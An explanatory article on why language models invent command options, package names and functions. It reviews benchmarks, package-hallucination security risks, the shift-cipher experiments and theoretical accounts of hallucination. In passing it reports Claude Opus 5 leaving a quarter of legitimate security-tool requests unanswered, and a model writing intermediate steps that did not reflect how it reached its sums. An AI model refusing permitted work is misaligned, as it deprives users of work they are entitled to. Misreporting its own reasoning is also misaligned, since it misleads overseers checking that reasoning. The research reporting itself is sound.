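Suppose a user wants to run a little-known tool without seeing its messages, and the option for this is `--silence`. After the model writes the tool's name, two hyphens are likely to follow, since commands in the training text often have a long option there. The next token has to name the option, and the model predicts it from patterns in that text. The text may include this tool's documentation a few times, but it also includes a great many commands for other programs, such as grep and the download program curl, that accept `--silent`.

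A toy calculation shows how the two might combine. Say that other tools use `silent` 99% of the time and `silence` 1% of the time, and that this general habit counts for as much as 20 sightings of the tool itself. If the training text shows the tool's real option n times, then

P(`silence`) = (n + 20 × 0.01) / (n + 20).

The correct name gets a probability of 10% after two sightings, about 50% after 20, and 99% after 2,000. Nobody has shown that language models follow this formula, but it illustrates why a model can be reliable on grep and unreliable on a tool that few people write about. Asking again may not help, because if the software always picks the most probable token, the model with two sightings will write `--silent` every time.

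The result looks right because it has two hyphens and an ordinary English word with an obvious meaning, and the model can sensibly explain what such an option would do. Li and colleagues found this substitution, `--silent` for `--silence`, in commands a model had written. The GNU rule that accepts shortened option names would not make `--silent` valid, because it is not the beginning of `--silence`.

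Foglift, a software company, found several such inventions in AI-written descriptions of its command-line tool that it had published. One command was `foglift audit --depth=deep --wait`, but the tool has no `audit` subcommand, `--depth` option or `--wait` option. Another used `foglift geo` where the real command is `foglift scan`. The inventions were plausible for a tool like this, and the company noticed that they followed the style of well-known tools, such as GitHub's `gh auth` and `vercel deploy --prod`.

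A likely continuation can do more harm when every part of it is real. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) asked the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to delete all empty folders in a directory. It wrote a suitable command but then added `rm -f /dev/null 2>&1`, which tries to delete a special file that Linux programs use to discard output. The addition corrupted the test system. Many commands end in `> /dev/null 2>&1`, which harmlessly discards their messages, so the model probably attached the wrong beginning to a familiar ending.

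### Exact commands for 1,642 tools

Li and colleagues measured how often models get the whole command right. Their test uses Kali Linux, a version of Linux with a large collection of security tools. Many of these tools are obscure, which makes them a good test of names that were rare in a model's training data. The test has 5,000 questions covering 1,642 tools, and each question describes in plain English a task that one command can do.

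The researchers ran 24 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each configuration answered first from the request alone, then with a list of 20 candidate tools that included the right one, and then with the candidates' documentation as well. The table gives the averages.

| What the model received | Right tool | Option score | Operand score | Whole command right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
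| Request only | 72.0% | 45.1% | 61.1% | 22.3% |
| Request and 20 tool names | 95.2% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 28.3% |
| Request, names and documentation | 94.6% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 73.1% |

The option score is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's options that are right) and recall R (the share of the right options that the model included):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the right command has two options and the model writes both plus an unwanted third, precision (P) is 2/3, recall (R) is 1 and the score is 0.8, even though the command as a whole would count as wrong.

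Giving a model a list of tool names nearly solves the problem of choosing a tool but barely improves the options it writes. Models therefore often choose the right program but write an incorrect command for it. When two Qwen3 models were given only the request, reasoning before answering raised the share of correct commands by only 2.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Adding full documentation raised it by 55 to 60 points in the same models.

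Stronger models produce more commands correctly from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got 61.7% of the commands exactly right from the request alone, while the best open-weight model got 41.3%. Claude Opus 5 scored only 44.0%, mainly because it left about a quarter of the requests unanswered, which Li and colleagues attribute to safety restrictions. It got 59.9% right among the requests it did answer. The researchers did not test the commercial models with documentation.

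Models repeatedly made four kinds of mistake. They mixed up the long and short forms of an option, such as `--domain` and `-d`. They turned operands into options, as in `st --client`. They made up long options for tools that have only short ones. They also confused singular and plural, as with `--symlink` and `--symlinks`. Each mistake follows a pattern that is right for some other tool, since many programs offer a long form for every short option. The singular might even work by accident, because a program that follows the GNU rule on abbreviations would accept `--symlink` for `--symlinks` if no other option begins that way. It would reject `--symlinks` if the real option were `--symlink`.

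### What documentation repairs

With the manual in the prompt, the model no longer has to recall the option. The prompt contains the exact string, and attention can copy information from it into the output. This probably explains most of the increase from 28.3% to 73.1%.

A model can still get options wrong when it has the manual. To build the test, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, each tool's documentation and had it write requests with matching commands. When they inspected the first results by hand, over half of the commands contained invented or misspelled options. They then had a model check every command against the manual, ran the ones that passed in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, and reviewed suspicious cases themselves. After also removing near-duplicates, they kept 8,504 of about 27,700 pairs.

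The 73.1% may overstate how well models with documentation handle ordinary requests. The test contains only commands that one model had written correctly with the manual, which probably leaves out many of the hardest options. However, the researchers also cut the documentation short when it didn't fit into the space they had allowed, which may have lowered the score by removing lines that some models needed.

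Other researchers have also found that supplying a manual is not enough. *The Command Line GUIde* (2025) describes a system that builds graphical menus for command-line programs, in which a model turns manual pages into formal descriptions of the valid commands. The model's first attempts had so many errors that they were unusable, even though most of the commands were simple. The descriptions became usable after models wrote test commands and repaired whatever failed.

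Documentation can even hinder a model. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* reports tests on functions for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. For common functions, the models' own knowledge was sufficient, and unsuitable documentation retrieved by a search system distracted them. The researchers therefore tried looking up documentation only when the model had low confidence or produced a name missing from an index of real functions.

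### Judging whether two commands do the same thing

All these scores depend on someone deciding which commands are correct, and a small change in a command's text can reverse its result or make no difference. GitKraken's *Introducing GitBench* describes a test of 204 cases for git, the program that most developers use to track changes in their code. One case, *Combined cleanup of untracked and ignored with directories in specific path*, requires a command that deletes every file in the folder `src` that git does not track, including those it has been told to ignore. The expected answer is the first command below. The other rows show what three near misses would do to the test files.

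| Command | The new file `new.py` | The ignored log and temporary folder |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -f -x -d src/` | deletes it | deletes them |
| `git clean -f -d src/` | deletes it | leaves them |
| `git clean -f -X -d src/` | leaves it | deletes them |
| `git clean -f -x src/` | deletes it | deletes them |

The command with a capital `X` leaves behind the one file that the command with neither `x` nor `X` would have deleted. The last command does the same thing as the expected answer, because in current versions of git `-d` makes no difference when the user names a folder. A grader that only compared text would mark all three alternatives wrong.

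Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem. Their scoring ignores the order of the options and accepts the long and short names listed in the manual, but they acknowledge that it can't recognise every valid variant. One request in their data was to run git with a particular working directory. The right answer, according to their review, is `git -C /home/user/project status`, though nothing in the request mentions `status`, and another git command in that position would have met it equally well. (The answer that the review corrected had used `--work-tree`, a real option that does something else.)

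Westenfelder and colleagues instead compare what the commands do. Asked for the disk usage of the current folder, a model might write `du -d 0 -h` where the answer key has `du -s .`. Both are right, but the first prints a figure like 1.2G and the second a long number. They run both commands in identical isolated systems, then give GPT-4 the request, the commands and the two outputs, and ask whether the commands are equivalent. GPT-4 gave the correct verdict for 95% of 600 pairs with this method, compared with 76% when it judged from the commands alone.

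The 95% comes from a fairly easy test. Half of the pairs were two correct answers to the same request. For the other half, the researchers matched each command with one from a different request, ten places further down the list. The two commands in such a pair are usually unrelated, so the result doesn't measure how well the method would separate `-x` from `-X`.

They also found many faults in an earlier test, which other researchers had selected by hand. Of its 224 pairs of requests and commands, 11 were duplicates and 102 had an error in the request, the command or the setup. Anyone who used that test to compare models was partly measuring these errors.

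### What helps with everyday commands

Westenfelder and colleagues tried four ways to improve a model's Bash commands on a corrected test of 300 requests. Parsing extracted the command from the surrounding text and formatting. The second method put 25 worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning trained a model further on about 40,000 requests with their commands. Constrained decoding let the model begin its answer only with the name of a real program. They scored the results with a less resource-intensive comparison of outputs, which had been right on 90% of the 600 pairs.

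| Model | No help | Parsing | Examples | Fine-tuning | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 12% | 32% | 34% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46% | 53% | 56% | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 26% | 58% | 50% | 51% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 61% | 62% | 62% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% | 73% | not tested | not tested |

Across the seven Llama and Qwen models, parsing added an average of 21 percentage points, examples added 19, and fine-tuning added 11. Constrained decoding helped all three Llama models and hurt all four Qwen models.

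Parsing doesn't change what a model knows about commands, so its success means that the small models had often written a suitable command but surrounded it with explanation or formatting. Fine-tuning did better than parsing for only one of the seven models, so much of its benefit may have come from training the models to write the command alone. These models are old now, but extra text around a suitable command can still lower a model's score.

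The study seems to contradict KaliBench's finding that options were the main obstacle. Westenfelder and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.1 gave to correct commands and found that the first token, which names the program, was on average thousands of times less probable than the tokens after it. They concluded that choosing the program was the hard part and that the right options would usually follow.

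The choice of tools could explain this. Everyday programs such as `find` and `du` appear all over the web with their options, while many Kali tools don't. The first token may also have a low probability because a chatbot tends to begin with a sentence or a formatting mark rather than the bare name of a command, whatever the program.

### Packages and functions

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package's name is as arbitrary as a command option's, and it may differ from the name used inside a program. For example, a Python programmer installs `PyYAML` but writes `import yaml`.

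The best-known measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. At around the same time, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found models recommending `pip install huggingface-cli` and registered an empty package under the unclaimed name to see whether people would install it. The correct command was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, and *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* calls the difference subtle. The real package installed a command called `huggingface-cli`, so the wrong name wasn't random.

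*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the questions from the large study. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the leading commercial models had hardly improved in about two years. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others at 4.8%. Across the five models, 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. The questions had been public since January 2025, so some models may have trained on them, which would make these rates misleadingly low.

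For smaller models that people run on their own computers, the rate of invented packages varies more with the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found in tests that these models invented packages for 0% to 10% of routine requests, but for 40% to 73% of requests written to induce this error.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, which would be very unlikely if they invented names at random. Of these names, 54 differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by the name used in code, and that models then treat it as the name to install. Models may also extend a naming scheme too far. For instance, `@ember/service` is a real part of the Ember web framework, but Ember ships it only inside its main package.

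Even Churilov had trouble telling which names were wrong. Earlier versions of the study counted 26 names as inventions shared by all five models, but the models had correctly used them to import real packages that are installed under different names. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

A model can also invent a function in a real library. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) reports one test in which the open-weight model MiniMax-M3, given a solvable Java task, called `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`. `CompletableFuture` is part of Java's standard library, but it has no such method. The name sounds like a method a programmer might well want.

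### When the request contains the false name

A wrong name can also come from the user's request, for example when the user has picked it up from an earlier answer. Dasu and colleagues mainly studied this case. They gave 17 open-weight models impossible requests, many of which named an option, package or function that doesn't exist.

One request was to compile a program with the option `-Zsecure-runtime` of rustc, the compiler for the language Rust. There is no such option, but 16 of the 17 models responded as if it existed. The response from the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models described the option as unstable and available only in a special "nightly" version of the compiler, gave the commands to install that version, and added a table of problems and fixes. Options that begin with `-Z` are in general unstable and do need a nightly compiler, so the response applied true facts about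 these options to one that doesn't exist.

Larger models were much better at refusing what theory rules out, such as a program that compresses every possible file. The four smallest went along with 84% of such requests and the five largest with 32%. For plausible names that don't exist, the rates were 88% and 61%. A known theorem comes up again and again in textbooks, but no textbook lists the packages that nobody has written. (The smaller models ran with compressed weights, so size may not account for the whole difference.)

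Misspelled package names misled the models 14% of the time, while correctly spelled but fictional npm package names misled them 94% of the time. A misspelling is usually close to a real name, so the model can correct it, but a name like `express-fastrouter` is built the same way as real names and has no obvious correction.

About two-thirds of the false answers came without any warning. The wording of the request also seemed to matter, since models went along with 64% of requests presented as internal documentation and 43% of those from someone learning the language. But each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves. These figures don't measure how often models invent names in everyday use, because the researchers planted the false names.

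### Invented names that become real

A developer can also change a tool so that a model's wrong guesses work. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, whose tool Beads is for AI agents. Yegge watched which commands the agents tried and added them to the tool, to "make their hallucinations real, over and over". Beads now has more than a hundred subcommands, and Yegge says nearly every guess works. This is possible only because the guesses follow a pattern. The method can't help with arithmetic, because the correct remainder is fixed.

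A stranger can also register a package under a name that a model invented, and its code may have nothing to do with what the model described. Of 2,282 names that models invented in Churilov's study, 25 had appeared in the registries about six months later, at least one of them with malicious code. Half of the suspect packages that Raj and Sahu flagged already existed when the model suggested them, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Installing one of those produces no error message, so the user may not find out that the model gave the wrong name.

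## How far next-token prediction explains the errors

A common explanation for all these mistakes, that a language model only predicts the next word, combines three facts about the model. It learned from text by raising the probability of whatever came next. It writes one token at a time and can't go back to change a digit. It also does the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a small network trained only on remainders has never seen ordinary text, but it still has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed amount of computation. It therefore makes sense to ask which of the three a given mistake depends on.

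### When the right answer is an unlikely piece of text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) turns the claim about training into a prediction. (Autoregression means generating each token from the ones before it.) If a model is basically a predictor of internet text, it should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability has no bearing on which answer is correct.

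Their main example, the shift cipher, is a form of modular addition. If the letters are numbered from 0 for A to 25 for Z, encoding a message with a shift of k replaces each letter x with (x + k) mod 26, and decoding subtracts k instead. With a shift of 13, the W of "Well" becomes J, because 22 + 13 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 26. With a shift of 2, it becomes Y. The rule is the same for all 25 shifts, so we would expect a person who can decode one to be able to decode the others.

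The researchers told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it one example, and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences from a news site.

| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly | Where the shift appears in web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | explanations of ciphers, as the simplest case |
| 2 | 2% | rarely |
| 3 | 76% | accounts of Julius Caesar, who used it |
| 13 | 51% | forums, where people use it to hide spoilers |
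| any other | under 3% | rarely |

They then kept the shift at 13 and made the answers less probable. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences with unlikely words in scrambled order. Its mistakes tended to turn odd text into normal text. When the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

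Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, explains why one might expect this:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the coded letters. The second measures how probable the answer is as text, whatever the input. Suppose a model decodes the cipher unreliably, so the letters favour "owl" over "own" by only 20 to 1, while "own" is 1,000 times more likely to end such a sentence. Then "own" wins by 50 to 1. If the model decoded the cipher well enough for the letters to favour "owl" by a million to one, "owl" would win by 1,000 to 1. The probability of the text should therefore matter less as a model gets better at the task. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out. They also predict which tasks are harder for a model, not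 which are impossible.

Similar gaps appeared in other tasks. When asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use, it got every answer wrong. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32% accuracy. Web text mentions reverse alphabetical order about 150 times less often than alphabetical order. But GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

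The drop from 51% to 13% is better evidence about the effect of next-token prediction than the gap between shifts of 2 and 3, because the task was the same and only the probability of the answer changed. The gap between shifts mainly shows that GPT-4 had not learned the general rule, since almost any neural network does better on tasks with more training examples, whatever its objective. Model size can also make up for rarity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not when those tasks, including modular addition, were mixed into ordinary training text at controlled rates.

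### The effect in models that reason first

GPT-4 had to decode those sentences without writing any steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had it decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. This raised its average accuracy across all the shifts to 32%. Without the steps, it had scored zero on most shifts. But GPT-4 was almost perfect on the same problem with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

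The probability of the answer still mattered. GPT-4 got 70% right when the answers were common words such as "mariner" and 26% when they were strings such as "xcbrouw". Other patterns looked more like calculation. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then improved again from 20 to 25, presumably because going back 25 letters is the same as going forward one. A shift of 13 requires the most steps when letters can be moved in either direction, yet accuracy jumped there, which suggests that GPT-4 had memorised this shift, the most common one on the web. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relied partly on memorisation and partly on unreliable reasoning.

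OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, narrowed some of these gaps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), it did about as well on the rare versions of the original tasks as on the common ones. The gap returned on harder tests, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used more hidden reasoning for the rare version. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy but used far more tokens than for first letters.

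More recently, *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. But the models it names, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old too, so these experiments don't measure how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026.

Among mistakes in exact tasks, next-token prediction best explains invented command options. For example, `--silent` is common in text, while `--silence` is rare. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls the more frequent candidate a "shortcut", which a model can produce even when the prompt favours the other. Next-token prediction explains wrong remainders less well. It suggests that GPT-4.1 would struggle with division by 57 because the task is rare, but there is no obvious reason why 59 should be more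 probable than 56.

### Whether errors must add up

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, makes a broader argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture. Models write one token at a time. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, the same form as the formula for close carries in long sums. With e at 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

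Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

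The assumption of equal chances is the easiest to reject. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens into k key tokens, which carry facts or logical steps, and the rest, which are easy to predict from the text around them:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If a 100-token answer has nine of these key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are practically never wrong, the answer is correct 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token had a 1% chance of error. They assembled this model from other people's results and haven't fitted it to data. They expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. That may be true of essays, but in a long sum the number of close carries grows in proportion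 to the number of digits, so the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, as LeCun argued, but at a lower rate.

If errors are not independent, long answers could be entirely correct more or less often than a calculation assuming independence predicts. If all of a model's errors fall in one answer out of twenty, the other nineteen are entirely correct, however long they are. But an early error can make later ones more likely. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a version of LeCun's argument in which each generated token takes the text slightly further from the human writing that the model learned from. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. The error rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the initial rate and c measures the effect of earlier errors. With q at 0.1% and c at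 0.05, the rate would reach about 1.1% by step 50. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody fitted q or c to a real model.

The shift cipher can test this because each letter is a separate small problem. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 models move every letter of a string forward by one. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy on N letters would follow e^(−aN), where e is the mathematical constant, not LeCun's error rate. One curve in the study is e^(−aN − bN²), whose extra term allows errors to become more frequent as the string gets longer.

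The model's ability to recover from errors makes the biggest difference. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on track or off track at each step. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning, then in the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, of the time, and this share no longer falls with length. Miranda proposes to test whether real systems with a checker behave like this, but reports no results. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that long exact texts are possible when a checker can reject bad steps.

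*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable when a model writes only the digits of an answer, but it describes written working poorly, because there the model can correct a mistake by redoing the step. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for long sums with no working, and much weaker as a general claim about language models.

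LeCun still considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, but his emphasis has changed. His 2024 slides listed "math" among the things language models were not good at. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he said that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, and that the physical world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

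### When training itself goes wrong

The compounding argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and then makes errors while generating text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, 2024) show that training can fail to teach accurate prediction in the first place. They gave models a network of points in which several separate paths lead out from a centre, and asked for the path to a particular end point. The task is easy when worked backwards from the end point, because only one path leads back to the centre.

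In next-token training, the model receives the correct beginning of each answer and predicts what follows. Given the first step of the correct path, it can predict the rest by following the only link onwards, without considering the end point. This shortcut fits most of the answer but teaches the model very little about choosing the first step, which is the only difficult one. Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, failed even on new problems of the same kind they had trained on. Training models to predict several tokens at once helped in some settings.

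Here the training objective does cause the failure, and a checker that makes the model retry can't supply a plan the model never learned. Addition resembles this task in one way, because the first digit of a sum can depend on columns the model has not yet written. But the experiment concerns paths, so it doesn't show that the same shortcut interferes with learning addition.

### The same amount of work for every token

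LeCun's slides also object that a model performs "a constant number of computational steps" between input and output. This limit doesn't come from predicting text. The small networks that struggled with parity had the same limit, although they were trained only on strings of bits. The limit helps explain why a model that gets a remainder wrong in one pass may get it right when it writes out the steps.

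But fixed computation doesn't make exact addition impossible. The versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with hand-written addition had the same limit and still added 30-digit numbers correctly. For sums of that length, the main obstacle was that ordinary training had not produced a solution the design allows.

The table matches some mistakes with their most likely sources. None of these explanations is certain, and several causes may contribute to one mistake.

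| Mistake | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| `--silent` instead of `--silence` | training on text in which other tools make `--silent` more probable |
| "No" to whether 15 is odd, then a correct division | writing the verdict before the working |
| a wrong carry in a long sum | having to estimate the carry before writing the columns that produce it |
| 59 for 1025 mod 57 | a single pass for the whole calculation, and too little practice with 57 |

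### Parrots and multiplication tables

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model stitches together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. People often take this to mean that a model can only repeat what it has read.

That stronger claim explains arithmetic poorly. A model that merely repeated common text would be unlikely to output that dividing by 57 leaves a remainder of 59, because people rarely write that. The error makes more sense as the result of a calculation that got the size of the answer roughly right. Researchers have also found parts of models that do arithmetic, and changing those parts changes the answer in mostly predictable ways.

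Sato tested the idea more directly by counting how often each product from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99 appears in a large collection of web text. If models retrieve products from memory, they should do better on those that appear more often. The correlation between frequency and correct answers was 0.27 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, but only 0.04 in the largest, with 72 billion. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory and more on rules.

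However, part of this fall is a statistical effect. The largest model got 98.6% of the products right, and a correlation can't be high when nearly all the results are the same. If no two products were equally common, the highest possible correlation would be √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the share of wrong answers. The last column below shows each model's correlation as a share of that maximum.

| Weights | Accuracy | Correlation with frequency | Highest possible | Share of the maximum |
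|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 27% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 26% |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 23% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 18% |

This adjustment is rough because many products are equally rare. The influence of frequency still falls with model size, but by slightly less than half instead of six-sevenths. Sato's other evidence for the same conclusion is that carrying lowered accuracy more in the larger models, as one would expect if they were calculating, since carrying makes no difference to reciting an answer.

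The results only rule out the idea that larger models multiply mainly by repeating text. They don't refute the original claim about meaning, since a pocket calculator also computes sums without understanding what numbers are for.

### Plus or quus

Even a model that calculates correctly might not be following the rule we think it is. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant a different operation, "quus":

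x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's "quus" rule gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If you have only ever added numbers below 57, your past answers fit both rules, so they can't show that 68 + 57 is 125 rather than 5. Similarly, someone who has seen n mod 57 only for whole numbers from 0 to 56 has seen every number stay the same, which also fits the rule "leave the number unchanged".

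Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. A model's training text and any test of the model are both finite records of use, so a good score can't establish that the model has learned addition in general. They argue that researchers should also test whether a model can state a rule in general form and keep applying it as the problems get larger.

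In one experiment, Barman and colleagues trained small models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on slightly longer ones. Qwen3-0.6B got 76% right at the trained lengths of up to 20 digits and none right at 21 or 22. With labels that helped it line up the columns, it got 92% right at the trained lengths and 73% at 21 and 22 digits, but only 34% at 23 and 24. They acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate trouble with the rule from trouble with reading longer numbers.

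The sceptic's problem applies to every finite learner, so these failures are not evidence for it, and a perfect score would not have solved it. A low score also doesn't show that a model learned something like quus, because it could just as well have learned plus and carried it out badly, as a tired person does. Kripke's solution is that other people correct us when we apply a rule wrongly. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test has no such community, only a fixed list of answers. This contrast seems less sharp for models whose developers used automatic checkers to correct a great many answers during training.

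Their most interesting result, which doesn't depend on the philosophy, came from giving larger models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right and asking them to write down every intermediate state before the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but all the intermediate states were correct in only 24 of those 90. It must have reached many of the other 66 sums in some other way, perhaps with the quick estimates it would use to answer immediately. A reader who checked only the sum would have no reason to doubt the written steps.

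## Why training rewards a guess over an admission of doubt

Next-token prediction helps explain why a model writes `--silent` when the right option is `--silence`, but not why it guesses instead of writing "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the guessing in two stages. Training on raw text makes some false statements statistically likely, even if the text contains no errors. Later training does too little to remove them, because most tests give an admission of doubt the same zero as a wrong answer. On those tests, even a guess that is unlikely to be right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

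### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues first compare generating valid text with classifying a given text as valid or false. They show that generation is at least as hard, in the sense that a model that is poor at distinguishing valid text from false text must also generate errors.

To prove this, they turn the model into a classifier. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible but false ones. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Half of its test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half are false texts picked at random. Then

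generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| generation error | the probability that the model generates a false text |
| classification error | the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | the ratio of valid to false texts, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong |
| δ | the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often they occur in the source of the training text |

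Suppose a little-known tool's quiet option has 100 plausible names, only one of which is right. A model with no information about which one gives each name a probability of 1%. That is below the threshold of 1/99, so the classifier rejects every name. It gets all the false items right and all the valid ones wrong, so its error is 1/2. No name is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/99, or about 98.99%, and the actual rate is 99%.

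The proof starts by doubling the classification error, which gives the share of valid test items that the classifier rejects plus the share of false texts that it accepts. The model gives each accepted false text a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all false texts, the model generates those texts at least a tenth of the time. The rejected valid items fall below this threshold, and the model generates texts below the threshold as often as they occur in the source, to within δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of its output below the threshold is false. Adding the two kinds of false output gives the inequality.

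Training on raw text tends to make δ small. If the model generated the texts above the threshold too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the average −log p penalty, so training tends to raise them. A model that always writes "I don't know" avoids the errors that the inequality would otherwise require. But if that phrase is rare in the source, δ is close to 1 and the model predicts text very badly.

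The inequality in the proof holds for any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, whether or not the model generates one token at a time. The argument therefore differs from LeCun's claim that errors build up token by token. The inequality doesn't determine the size of the classification error, which depends on the kind of fact the model has to get right.

### Names seen once and sums that follow a rule

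We can use the training text to estimate how often a model will get arbitrary facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) do this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear exactly once, the sample has probably missed many others by chance. The share of the sample made up of facts seen once estimates the chance that the next fact drawn will be one the sample missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model trained only on that text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

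The 2025 version covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. With probability at least 99%,

generation error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. The estimate is a rough guide at best. When Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to measure precise coefficients for facts seen once and for miscalibration, the values varied a great deal between models and datasets, so they relied only on the general relationship.

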